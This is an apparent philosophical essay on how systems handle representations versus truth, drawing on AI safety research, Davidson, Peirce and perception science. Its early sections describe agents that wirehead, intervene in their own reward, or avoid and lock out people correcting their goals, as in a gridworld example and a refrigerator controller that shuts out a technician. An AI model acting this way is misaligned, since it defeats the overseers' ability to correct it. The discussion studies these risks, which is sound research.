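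Hibbard argues that an agent can score by its present model without making that model the permanent standard. The agent should learn its model from its history of actions and observations, rather than choose a new one by predicting what it would be worth. The controller then comes to believe that the air is at 11 °C because its evidence supports that belief, regardless of the poor score.

A difficulty remains when somebody else wants to change the model. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent that takes into account that its future self will act on the new version may try to preserve the present one, since that future self might pursue something else. An agent that plans as though the present version will guide all its later actions doesn't have this reason to preserve it.

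They illustrate this with an agent that moves around a grid and is supposed to gather diamonds. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user in the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by. An agent that takes this correction into account avoids the user and gathers rocks, while one that ignores it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

Suppose the refrigerator's probe has drifted by four degrees, the controller's model treats it as accurate, and the technician arrives to enter the correction. The controller normally cools the air to 5 °C. According to its present model, the correction would make it chill the medicines to 1 °C, which is below the permitted range. A controller that protects its model might lock the technician out to protect the medicines, and it would then be taking its own model as ground truth. A controller that ignored changes to its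 model would let the technician in, but it would also do nothing to stop a vandal from entering a false correction.

The same choice arises when utility depends on what people judge to be good, because an agent might change those people. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the standpoint of people at another time.

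### A goal about the wrong variable

Even with these safeguards, the agent computes utility using a model that may be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard imagines someone mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and trying to dry their hair with it. This is an ordinary false belief that better evidence can correct.

Better evidence helps less when the model is accurate but the goal is attached to the wrong part of it. A designer can't write a utility function over the variables of a model that the agent hasn't yet learned. In Hibbard's account, the designer therefore supplies a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in its model that fits, but it may find nothing or several things.

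The refrigerator's specification might be "the temperature of the medicines". A learned model could contain separate values for the air around the probe, the air by the door and the liquid in the vials. If the agent took the specification to mean the air around the probe, it might point the fan there and keep that spot at 5 °C while the vials by the door warmed up. The reading would be accurate and nobody would have tampered with anything, but the agent would be pursuing a real temperature that the pharmacy didn't care about.

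Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that matching is especially hard when designers can't interpret the agent's internal states, as with a neural network. They propose that the agent learn its utility function from rewards, under a restriction they explain with the example of a fridge. Seeing milk in the fridge should tell you that there is some, but merely deciding to look should not tell you whether there is any. Someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes already knows what they will see, so seeing it is no evidence that the fridge contains milk.

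For each state that an action might lead to, Everitt and Hutter's agent predicts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward the true utility function would assign, given its current beliefs about that function. If the sensor is rigged, the agent is nearly certain that it will report the maximum reward, but much less certain that the true utility function would assign that reward. Everitt and Hutter allow only actions for which the two predictions agree, and prove that an agent with this restriction values states of the world and not the rewards themselves. They leave open how to give the agent suitable starting beliefs about utility.

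Learning a goal from rewards also brings back the problem of the frog. Designers may send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what it was. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, warn that the agent may conclude that the designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that". The two have always occurred together in the agent's experience, as flies and small dark things have in the frog's pond.

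### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* asks what it would mean for an AI to have the right variable when the goal comes from a person whose model of the world differs from its own. Wentworth begins with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, which plays the same part as the refrigerator's reading. One world has a genocide under way, but the person doesn't rank that world lower because the country where it is happening hardly appears in the pictures. Any mass graves that do appear are probably in pictures of news broadcasts, so the AI may learn only that the person dislikes such news, and come to favour worlds in which killings go unreported.

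The obvious correction is to aim at what people value, regardless of what they believe about it. This is difficult because most of what people value consists of latent variables, which are defined within a person's model of the world and inferred, never observed directly. People care about trees and the happiness of strangers, not patterns of light on the retina, and they want the strangers to actually be happy. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts likewise wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish.

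An AI that tries to help may therefore predict badly if it uses the person's model, but if it uses a better one, it may have no variable for what the person cares about. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because people can't foresee all the effects of an action and may lack the concepts to understand it. Wentworth suggests that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model at all.

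Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, replied that nobody should impose a general method of translation from outside. An AI that has a person's utility function exactly right can still make plans the person has reason to reject, for example if it believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief. Demski would have the AI reason from the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. The AI would still use its own model if they would endorse trusting it. People also have some practice at discovering that something they valued isn't real and deciding what to value instead.

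Wentworth thought this made a lot of sense, and leaned further towards treating the problem as a question of when a person would accept the AI's model over their own. Demski's proposal seems right about who should decide, but an AI would still have to learn what people would endorse on reflection, which may be no easier than learning what their variables refer to.

### When the model changes

An agent can run into the same problem with its own goal just by learning more. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses "ontology" to mean the set of things and states that an agent's model includes. An agent taught classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no well-defined atoms, so the goal no longer determines which states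 are good.

A goal defined over the states in an agent's model discourages the agent from tampering with its inputs, but it may lose its meaning when the model improves. Defining the goal over the inputs instead avoids this problem, since they stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it.

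De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model. Let U be the utility function on the old model's states, and let φ give, for each new state, a probability for each old one. The agent can then value a new state by averaging U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a second function in the other direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting with that model and translating the result back should give nearly the new model's own prediction.

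The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best mapping that de Blanc's program found in ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. This mapping gives the right-hand cell a value of 1 and the others 0, as one would hope.

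De Blanc's mapping gives less clear results for other goals. In the old corridor, the third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. If the agent's goal had been to stand in that cell, the mapping would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new third cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the programmers meant "one step from the right" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left". The structure of the two models doesn't record which they meant. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite number of states.

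Some variables are easier than others to translate between agents. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that the parts are independent once the variable is known. The paper proves that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if each part by itself is enough to reveal hers.

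If each part on its own reveals Alice's variable, then that variable is something the parts have in common, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common. Conversely, Bob could choose either part as his variable, so Alice's variable is guaranteed to be recoverable from his only if each part reveals it on its own.

Temperature passes the test in a gas at equilibrium, because every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature and the chunks are otherwise independent. A goal of keeping still, well-mixed air at 5 °C should therefore survive a change of physics fairly well. If the door is open and the air is warmer on one side, the parts don't share a single temperature, and the theorem no longer guarantees a translation. Wentworth and Lorell also say that such variables don't always exist. The theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions about those parts,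 but an agent often changes its model because the new one predicts better. Even when a translation exists, somebody still has to choose which variable to translate.

Other recent work defines translation more precisely but doesn't remove that choice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives conditions under which a linear function can convert one model of human beliefs into another. *Math for AI safety* presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt on inferring an agent's model from its behaviour. If the agent always chooses optimally, even as conditions change, observers who know its utility function can recover its model of everything that affects its utility. But nobody knows the utility function of a person. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values don't define a single fixed target, and that even precisely specified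 intentions would be of little use to an AI without an accurate model of the situation.

An accurate model isn't enough either, because it doesn't supply the right aim. If two controllers with well-grounded sensors both detect that the probe has drifted and the air is too warm, only the one that scores modelled temperature has a goal that favours starting the compressor. A sceptic will point out that "the air" in that controller's goal is only another variable in its model.

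## The view that no system has anything but representations to check against

The sceptic's remark about that variable applies to everything else in the pharmacy, because no check there compares the figure 7 with the air itself. If the technician doubts the probe and puts a second thermometer in the refrigerator, the result is another reading. If the technician tests both in melting ice, someone has to believe that the slush is ice and water at 0 °C. Opening the door and feeling the air produces a sensation, and then a belief about the air.

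If this view is right, the contrast between systems that take their representations as the truth and systems that defer to the world is mistaken. On this view, every system, human or machine, corrects a representation by replacing it with another, and "deferring to the world" just means deferring to the representation we trust more. The view goes further than the regress of checkers, which was about whether checks are reliable, because it implies that even a perfectly reliable check would give us only a representation.

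### Davidson's argument about reasons

The best-known argument of this kind is in the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1981 essay "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). Davidson asks how a sensation could justify a belief, although we would naturally say that what someone sees justifies their belief that a green light is flashing.

One answer begins with modest beliefs, such as "I seem to see a green flash", about which people perhaps cannot be wrong. But a belief limited to what the sensation contains isn't about any light, so it can't support a conclusion about one. A bolder answer is that the sensation itself justifies the belief that there is a light. If we know about someone's sensation, we can infer that a light is probably present. The person having the sensation can make that inference only if they also believe they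 are having it, and then one belief is supporting another.

Davidson concludes that sensations cause beliefs but are not reasons for them, since a sensation can't be true and nothing can follow from it. In his words, "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". Putting something between the belief and the world, such as an observation, doesn't help, because it either merely causes the belief, which gives no reason for it, or delivers information that may be false, as the drifted probe's reading was.

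The step from "sensations cause beliefs" to "sensations do nothing else for beliefs" is weak, because a thing can both cause a belief and support it. The philosopher Michael Ayers, who calls two of Davidson's claims "dogmas of idealism", argues that perceptual states have content of their own, though not the conceptual kind that beliefs have. A probe's reading is a simpler case. It can be accurate or inaccurate without being a belief, and a Kalman filter calculates how far the reading should move an estimate.

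This criticism isn't enough to defend the distinction, because the sceptic can drop Davidson's claim about sensations and say instead that only a representation, whether or not it is a belief, can correct a representation.

### Why Davidson still holds that truth is objective

Davidson denies that truth is nothing more than agreement among representations. A sentence can belong to one consistent set and its negation to another, so consistency can't be what makes a sentence true. An utterance's truth depends on what its words mean and on how the world is arranged, and any single belief may be false. In 1987 he said he regretted the label "coherence theory", because others who held that only beliefs justify beliefs had gone on to treat reality as a construct of thought. Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, accordingly reads Davidson's view as a theory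 of justification and not of truth.

Davidson still has to explain why a coherent set of beliefs should be mostly true. He imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker accepts and what is going on at the time. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever a rabbit runs past, the interpreter takes it to be about rabbits. The interpreter has to start this way, because working out what the speaker believes requires knowing what the words mean, and vice versa. So in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. A speaker can be wrong about a particular rabbit, but if the speaker seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, the interpreter would have misunderstood them.

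The speaker and the interpreter might share their mistakes. Davidson therefore adds an interpreter who knows everything about the world and uses the same method. This interpreter would also find the speaker mostly right, by standards that are in fact correct.

The refrigerator example shows how little this guarantees. An interpreter who saw the log show 7 whenever the air was at 11 °C, and 3 whenever it was at 7 °C, would conclude that "7" in the log meant 11, and so would miss the drift. To find the error, the interpreter would have to know what the log is for, which the pharmacy determines. Davidson could fairly reply that his argument concerns speakers with desires and intentions, and that an interpreter can detect errors only by making sense of a speaker as a whole. But even for people, the argument supports the claim that most of their beliefs are true without helping to find the false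 ones. A pharmacist could be right about nearly everything and still dispense spoiled medicine because of one wrong figure.

In the 2001 book, Davidson says he would most like to correct the essay's impression that perception plays no role in our beliefs about the world. On his account, someone perceives that it is snowing when, in the right circumstances, falling snow causes them, through the senses, to believe that it is snowing. The philosopher John McDowell agrees that the snow affects what people believe, but thinks that thoughts could have no content unless experience did more than cause them. Coll Mármol (2007) defends Davidson, arguing that thought can be in touch with reality without this further appeal to experience.

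### A world inside the model

Language models seem to fit the sceptic's description especially well. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, argues that a model organises its representations of words into a structure with its own coherence, "a representational world within", and does not refer to the world outside. When a model invents a citation, Fazi thinks the citation is plausible and false only in the readers' world, much as a glitch on a screen bothers the viewer and not the computer. On this account, an output is true for the model to the extent that it fits the model's own encodings.

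Fazi also denies that anyone has direct access to reality, so the model's position is not simply a worse version of ours. On this view, people and models have different worlds and would have to build a third one to share, as people would with visiting aliens.

Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, objects that there is only one world. The argument comes from a 1974 paper by Davidson, who attacked the idea that two languages could divide up reality so differently that neither could be translated into the other. Davidson argued that we can recognise something as a language only if we can translate much of it, and that we can locate a disagreement only if we agree about much else. Denson argues that, in the same way, readers can identify an invented citation only because they take most of the model's output to be about the things they talk about themselves. If the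 model's sentences were about a separate world, they wouldn't be false about ours.

Denson also suggests that a model's words come to be about the shared world through the people who wrote its training text, who in effect serve as its senses. These people had beliefs about their surroundings. Training breaks the link between any one belief and any one output, but the beliefs still shape the output as a whole.

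Denson's argument shows that readers have to treat a model's sentences as being about our world if they want to call some of them false. Denson recognises the danger of circularity and replies that readers have no alternative. But the argument is weaker as an account of the model, because what readers need to assume doesn't settle what, if anything, the model's internal states are about.

Fazi's claim that coherence is the model's standard faces a different problem, even for a model that only predicts text. During pre-training, a prediction may fit everything the model has encoded and still count as an error because the training text continues differently. The training algorithm then changes the encodings. So the standard in training lies outside the model's representations, in the text at least.

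Fazi's description fits a text-only model better once training ends, because the model's output then depends only on its encodings and the prompt. But these don't determine whether the output is true. A citation of a paper that nobody wrote is false however well it fits the model's encodings.

### Truth as commitment

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds a related view, inferentialism, which explains meaning by what follows from what, without starting from reference. Someone understands "apple" if they know that an apple is a fruit, and that calling an apple green rules out calling the same apple red. Speakers keep track of which claims each of them is committed to and entitled to make. For Brandom, to call a claim true is to commit oneself to it, not to describe a relation between the claim and the world.

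Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply this to text-only models. These models learn inferences, such as from "apple" to "fruit", from examples rather than explicit rules of logic. Arai and Tsugawa propose that truth for such models is consensus, so an output is correct if it follows the norms that the model and the people it deals with establish together. A low rating in preference tuning works as a sanction. Models can also rate one another, which would give them norms without people being involved.

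Arai and Tsugawa argue that models lack a representational tie to the world by imagining that someone replaces every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably then say the same. This shows that people can break the connection between a model and the facts, but they can also break a thermometer's connection to temperature by repainting its scale, and thermometers still measure temperature. Arai and Tsugawa also describe such changes as distorting truths about the world, which makes sense only if the colour of apples doesn't depend on the text.

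Treating consensus as truth also makes it hard to describe a mistake shared by a whole community, as Haugeland pointed out. If every rater thinks a poisonous mushroom is edible, the model's answer "edible" is true by consensus, but a forager who relies on it still falls ill.

Brandom tries to avoid this result. As Arai and Tsugawa report, he distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct, and he later added that the world has a conceptual structure independent of us. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that this addition undermines an account in which reality appears only in language, and Arai and Tsugawa are sympathetic to his objection. A theory that starts from commitments therefore doesn't have to make agreement the standard, and Arai and Tsugawa's version does so partly because it gives up the independent conceptual structure that Brandom added.

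### The means of checking and what is checked

The sceptic is right that nobody checks a representation without using others, but it doesn't follow that representations are the standard. The length of a table is not a fact about rulers, even though nobody measures it without a ruler or something that does the same job. We use the ruler and our beliefs about its marks to check whether the table is as long as we thought.

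The difference is easiest to see when a check goes against everyone's expectations. In 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, working in Ernest Rutherford's Manchester laboratory, fired alpha particles, which are fast, heavy and positively charged, at sheets of metal. Physicists then commonly pictured the atom as a ball with its positive charge spread thinly throughout, and nothing in such a ball could turn an alpha particle back. Geiger and Marsden counted flashes on a screen placed where only particles bouncing off the metal would hit it. About one particle in 8,000 bounced back from platinum. Rutherford later said it was as if a 15-inch shell had bounced off tissue paper. In 1911 he proposed that the atom's positive charge was concentrated in a tiny nucleus.

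Every step of this work relied on representations. Geiger and Marsden had to take each flash as a sign of a particle, trust their shielding and write down their counts, and neither of them ever saw an atom. But if their picture of the atom had been the standard, they would have counted almost no flashes, as it predicted. They counted more because the number of flashes depended on the platinum, whatever anyone believed about it.

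A coherentist can reply that one belief overturned another, since the belief that particles had come back clashed with the belief that the charge was spread out. That is true, but coherence doesn't determine which belief should go. Rejecting the counts would also have removed the clash, with much less work. The lunar lander's software similarly rejected good altitude readings.

The new picture of the atom could have failed in the same way. Rutherford calculated that the number of particles deflected through an angle θ should be proportional to

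1 / sin⁴(θ/2),

so that a screen at 60° should show nine times as many flashes as the same screen at 120°. Geiger and Marsden published new counts in 1913, and the ratio was close to nine. If Rutherford had wanted only a picture that fitted what physicists already believed, nobody would have needed to count again.

Davidson could accept all of this. The platinum caused beliefs about flashes, just as falling snow causes beliefs about snow. He denies only that such a cause is a reason for the belief. His argument is about reasons, so it doesn't settle whether a system's beliefs change when the facts differ from what it expects. That depends on what can cause those beliefs to change.

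### Peirce on signs and inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) included causes of this kind in his theory of signs. Legg, in *Peirce and Generative AI*, explains that Peirce sorted signs by how they connect to their objects. An icon resembles its object, as a map of Australia has the country's shape. A symbol, such as the word "city", depends on convention. An index, such as a sky turned yellow by a distant bushfire, has a real connection to its object, often a causal one.

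Legg's claim that an index has an unmediated connection to its object is compatible with Fazi's claim that nobody has unmediated access to reality, because a connection is not the same as access. An index picks out the thing that a claim has to fit, but doesn't make the claim correct. A fire colours the sky whether or not anyone notices, and someone who does notice may mistake the light for a sunset. At Thule, the radar echo was an excellent index of the moon, but the system reported missiles.

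Correcting the claim takes inquiry, which Legg illustrates with an imaginary beetle. Someone finds a bright pink beetle and names it *Lamprima roseata*. At first the name is an index, tied to the specimen in front of them. They then add descriptions, such as that it mates at dusk, which create expectations about other specimens. Later encounters complicate the descriptions, since the beetles don't mate on cloudy nights. Other people have to adopt the name, look for more beetles and connect what they find with the rest of biology. Nobody gets outside their descriptions, but the beetles' behaviour determines whether the next observation fits those descriptions.

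Inquiry can even correct a definition. Legg notes that for Democritus, "atom" meant something indivisible. People have since split atoms, yet arguably they are still talking about the same thing he was.

As Legg presents him, Peirce ties truth to a community of inquirers that has no fixed limits and may come to know more than any of its members does now. This gives us a concept of truth but no test that could certify a claim as true once and for all. Davidson thinks that theories defining truth as the final outcome of science either add nothing or have obvious counterexamples. One counterexample seems to be the temperature in the refrigerator at three o'clock one morning, when the log was switched off. There was such a temperature, but perhaps no amount of inquiry will ever recover it. We can still accept Peirce's advice to leave every claim open to future evidence and inquirers, even if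 we don't define truth by inquiry.

Legg argues that language models have symbols but no indices, so they are not accountable to particular objects, which is why they invent things. The supporting evidence concerns models from 2022 to 2024 and includes OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The argument is strongest for a model that works from text alone. A model that reads a thermometer has an index in Peirce's sense, as does one that runs a program and detects a crash. Legg limits the conclusion to models "as currently implemented". Legg also requires inquirers to act in a shared environment, get feedback from it and belong to a community.

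### Drawing the distinction by how systems revise

Two refrigerators can both have nothing but representations and still differ in whether a test can correct them. In each, the main probe reads 7 and a second probe reads 11. The first refrigerator's software follows the pharmacy's old rule and discards the 11, whatever the condition of the probes. The second refrigerator's software calls the technician, who tests both probes in melting ice, and it then uses whichever probe reads close to zero. It will drop the 7 if the main probe fails the test, and the result depends on the probe's condition, not on what the software predicted.

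We can describe this difference without claiming that either machine or the technician compares a reading directly with the air. The sceptic's argument rules out deference as a single act of looking past one's representations. Deference has to be a pattern in how a system revises its representations over time, in which errors tend to produce evidence against themselves and that evidence can lead the system to correct them.

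The second refrigerator does rely on the belief that melting ice is at 0 °C. Salt in the ice would lower its temperature, and the technician could test for salt on another day, relying on something else. Davidson distinguishes between each belief and all beliefs, and a system can likewise treat any of its representations as possibly false without doubting them all at once. It takes a representation as ground truth only if it would keep that representation whatever evidence came in.

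The pattern of revision has to include what the system counts as an improvement. Otherwise, the refrigerator whose goal is the logged figure would pass the test.

According to Davidson, anyone who doubts their own beliefs must also know that a belief is a state that may or may not fit reality. The second refrigerator discards a bad reading without any notion that it is a reading. In Thomas Metzinger's terms, it does not recognise a representation as a representation.

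## Must a system know that its representations are representations?

The five views disagree about whether a system can stop taking its representations as the truth without recognising that they are representations. The refrigerator with the melting-ice test seems to do this. Smith would say it is impossible, because his conditions for judgment include telling appearance from reality. Reynolds requires only working routes from an error to its repair. According to teleosemantics, a frog's signal can be correct or incorrect even though frogs presumably never think about signals.

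The disagreement is partly about what "knowing" would involve. A system could have a concept of error that it can apply to any of its beliefs, or it could have a mechanism that responds to certain errors without representing them as errors. Adult humans have both, so it is hard to tell from their everyday behavior which one they are relying on when they correct a mistake.

### Davidson on surprise

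In his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", Davidson argues that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a coin in their pocket, turns the pocket out and finds nothing. The empty pocket might startle them in any case, but to be surprised, Davidson thinks, they must notice a contrast between what they believed before and what they believe now. They then believe that the earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He adds that having any belief requires having a stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprises of this kind.

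Without the concept, a creature can still tell colours and shapes apart, learn to find more food, and treat new things as it treated similar old ones. For Davidson, none of this shows that it grasps the difference between what it believes and what is the case. He compares the case to that of an observer who explains a heat-seeking missile's movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may have no better explanation, but the desire belonged to the people who built the missile.

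The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined a harder case. Arthur, a "superdog" with no language and no company, finds that a new metal won't bend after he heats it. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then builds a hotter fire, which works. Davidson accepts that if Arthur is surprised, Arthur has thoughts about his own beliefs. But language is the only clear sign of such thoughts that Davidson offers. Two speakers who respond to the same object and to each other can get the idea of a world that doesn't depend on either of them, much as a surveyor needs two positions to work out a distance. Davidson admits he cannot show that this is the only way to get that idea.

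Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), replies that "a concept of belief" can mean several things. On a demanding reading, it is the ability to attribute a false belief to someone. On a lenient reading, it is only an understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. Roskies uses evidence from children to argue that Davidson's argument fails at one step or another on either reading.

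### What children can do, and when

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic test of whether children understand that a person's belief can misrepresent the world in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both versions of the story, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

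John Flavell and colleagues used a sponge that looked like a rock to test whether children could distinguish appearance from reality. After handling it, many three-year-olds gave the same answer when asked what it looked like and what it really was. Most children could answer the two questions differently a year or two later.

Yet a three-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has a belief about the ball. So beliefs don't seem to require the demanding concept. Some psychologists think the spoken tests underestimate young children, and that infants who can't yet talk already expect other people to act on false beliefs. If so, the demanding concept doesn't depend on language. Roskies allows that these infants may have something short of real beliefs. Other laboratories have had mixed success repeating the infant results.

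Roskies supports the lenient reading with an experiment by Karen Wynn. Five-month-old infants watched her put one toy behind a screen and then another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes the longer looking as a sign of surprise in creatures without language.

Davidson could reply that the infants' longer looking shows only that the mismatch startled them, not that they compared a belief with the world. But if that is right, a mismatch can affect a creature that has no concept of belief. Davidson's argument is then about which creatures' states should be called beliefs. It doesn't show that other creatures can't find and correct their errors.

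### Metzinger on transparency

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger asks why experience so rarely seems to be a representation. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, he calls a conscious representation transparent when attention can't reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it. Someone looking at a book sees a book and takes it for reality, without noticing their brain constructing an image of it. "Transparency is a special form of darkness," Metzinger writes, but he also thinks it is useful because it saves the brain work and keeps the animal from getting lost in its own internal processing.

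Transparency comes in degrees, and its opposite is opacity. Conscious thought is usually opaque, since people thinking about tomorrow generally know that they are thinking. Sight is nearly always transparent, but a drawing of a cube that flips between two orientations can briefly make viewers aware of the brain's part in what they see. In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows it is a dream, so almost everything is opaque except the dreamer's own self, which still seems real. Metzinger considers opacity a great advantage because it lets a system represent that some of its contents may be false and take this into account in thinking and acting.

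He applies the term only to conscious representations, so a refrigerator's reading is neither transparent nor opaque in his sense unless the refrigerator is conscious. His point about access does carry over to machines. A system with no information about how it arrived at a reading can't doubt the reading on that basis.

A system that doesn't know its representations are representations may still correct them. Someone might mistake crumpled paper for a cat, then see paper when the wind turns it over. One transparent experience has replaced another, perhaps without the person thinking about experiences. Transparency explains why the person didn't suspect a mistake at first, but not why a mistake would last.

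### Burge on perceptual constancy

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), argues that the separation between an object and its appearance begins at a much more basic level than Davidson thought. When a friend walks from two metres away to four, the image on the retina shrinks to half its height, but the friend doesn't seem to shrink because the visual system takes distance into account. It also allows for changes in lighting when representing colour and changes in angle when representing shape. Psychologists call these abilities perceptual constancies.

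The pattern of light on the retina never fully determines what is in the scene, because many different scenes could produce it. The visual system forms a representation of an object from the pattern by following regular principles, but on Burge's account it doesn't represent those principles, any more than the planets represent Kepler's laws. The resulting representation can be accurate or inaccurate. Many animals have perceptual constancies but no language, so Burge concludes that a creature can represent objects, and misrepresent them, without any concept of truth or belief.

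A reviewer of *Origins of Objectivity* finds this criticism of Davidson devastating in general, though unfair in places, and questions what Burge counts as perception. Salmon recognise their home stream by smell after crossing thousands of miles of ocean. Burge denies that this is perception because, as far as anyone knows, their sense of smell doesn't determine the direction and distance of anything. The reviewer thinks that picking out a stable source from a changing mixture of chemicals ought to count as perception.

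Wherever the line falls, a constancy does not detect mistakes. The Ames room is a distorted room that looks rectangular through a peephole. A person in the far corner appears tiny because the visual system gets the distance wrong and adjusts the perceived size accordingly. The mechanism that normally keeps perceived size constant produces the error, and knowing about the trick doesn't make the person look bigger. Software that corrected the refrigerator's probe for a weak battery would likewise separate the air temperature from the electrical signal, but it would still miss a drift with some other cause. Burge makes a good case that a system can represent an object without a concept of representation, but this doesn't settle whether it needs that concept to find its errors.

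### Telling imagination from perception

Adults know that imagining something is different from seeing it, so their mistakes can show whether they rely on that knowledge to tell the two apart. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects onto it, and none of them noticed the projections.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a version of this online. Participants imagined a striped pattern at a certain angle while watching flickering noise, and rated how vivid the imagined pattern was. On the last trial, without warning, a real pattern slowly emerged until it was barely detectable. It was at the imagined angle for some participants and at right angles to it for others. The researchers then asked whether there had been a real pattern or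 only an imagined one. Each person had only one such trial, because people who learn that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

If the brain keeps imagination and perception separate, it shouldn't matter whether the pattern's angle matches the imagined one. If the brain discounts whatever matches the thing a person is trying to imagine, a matching pattern should seem less real. If it adds the two signals together and treats the sum as real when it is strong enough, a matching pattern should seem more real. Of the 272 participants, 41% of those with a matching pattern judged it real, compared with 25% of the others. In the matching group, people who judged the pattern real also rated their imagery as more vivid, with an average of 3.12 against 2.16 for those who didn't.

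Both results support the idea that the signals mix. A second experiment, with 339 people, left out the real pattern. Participants who wrongly thought there had been one rated their imagery at 2.80, compared with 2.29 for the rest.

The participants needed the concept of imagination to understand the question, but the concept didn't supply the answer, which seems to have come from a mechanism that checks whether a signal passes a threshold. People also had little insight into their mistakes. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found that confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality.

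These patterns were faint, and people usually have more evidence for telling whether they are seeing something or imagining it. *Imagery* (2026) points out that vividness can't be the only criterion, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often summon or move an image at will.

A brain needs a way to tell imagination from perception only if it uses the same system for both. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, give the example of someone imagining turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door. This helps only if the imagined couch behaves as a real one would. A brain with a complete second copy of its perceptual system could do this without any risk of confusion, but the copy would be very wasteful. Brains seem to reuse the original instead. No single sign reliably shows whether the system is perceiving or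 imagining, because imagination can be rich in detail, images can come to mind involuntarily, and people also control their attention when they perceive things. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore expect the brain to weigh several signs together.

On this account, a system that plans with its perceptual machinery needs some mark of where a signal came from, but it may not need to understand what imagining is. Many errors would remain even if the mark were perfect. The drifted probe's reading, for example, would be wrong even though it was correctly marked as coming from outside.

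### What language models can tell about themselves

A model's confidence in an answer is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that models trained only to predict text tend to be fairly well calibrated, but that most tests then reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 10% chance of being right is worth taking. They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p can then expect

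p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and answering pays only when the model is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI published figures for two 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. So it was right on about 46% of the questions it answered, against 24% for o4-mini. This suggests that something in GPT-5-thinking-mini picked out many of the questions it would have got wrong.

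In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report finding part of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked about a person, the model declined to answer by default. Certain features (patterns of internal activity that stand for something) responded to known entities and switched this default off. This happened for the basketball player Michael Jordan but not for "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up. When the researchers activated these features artificially, the model invented facts about Batkin. The features can also misfire without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model didn't have the answer.

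Familiarity is an imperfect sign of knowledge, much as vividness is an imperfect sign of reality. A language model can also explain that language models invent references, and then invent one itself. As with the people who mistook their imagery for a real pattern, having a concept doesn't guarantee applying it in a particular case.

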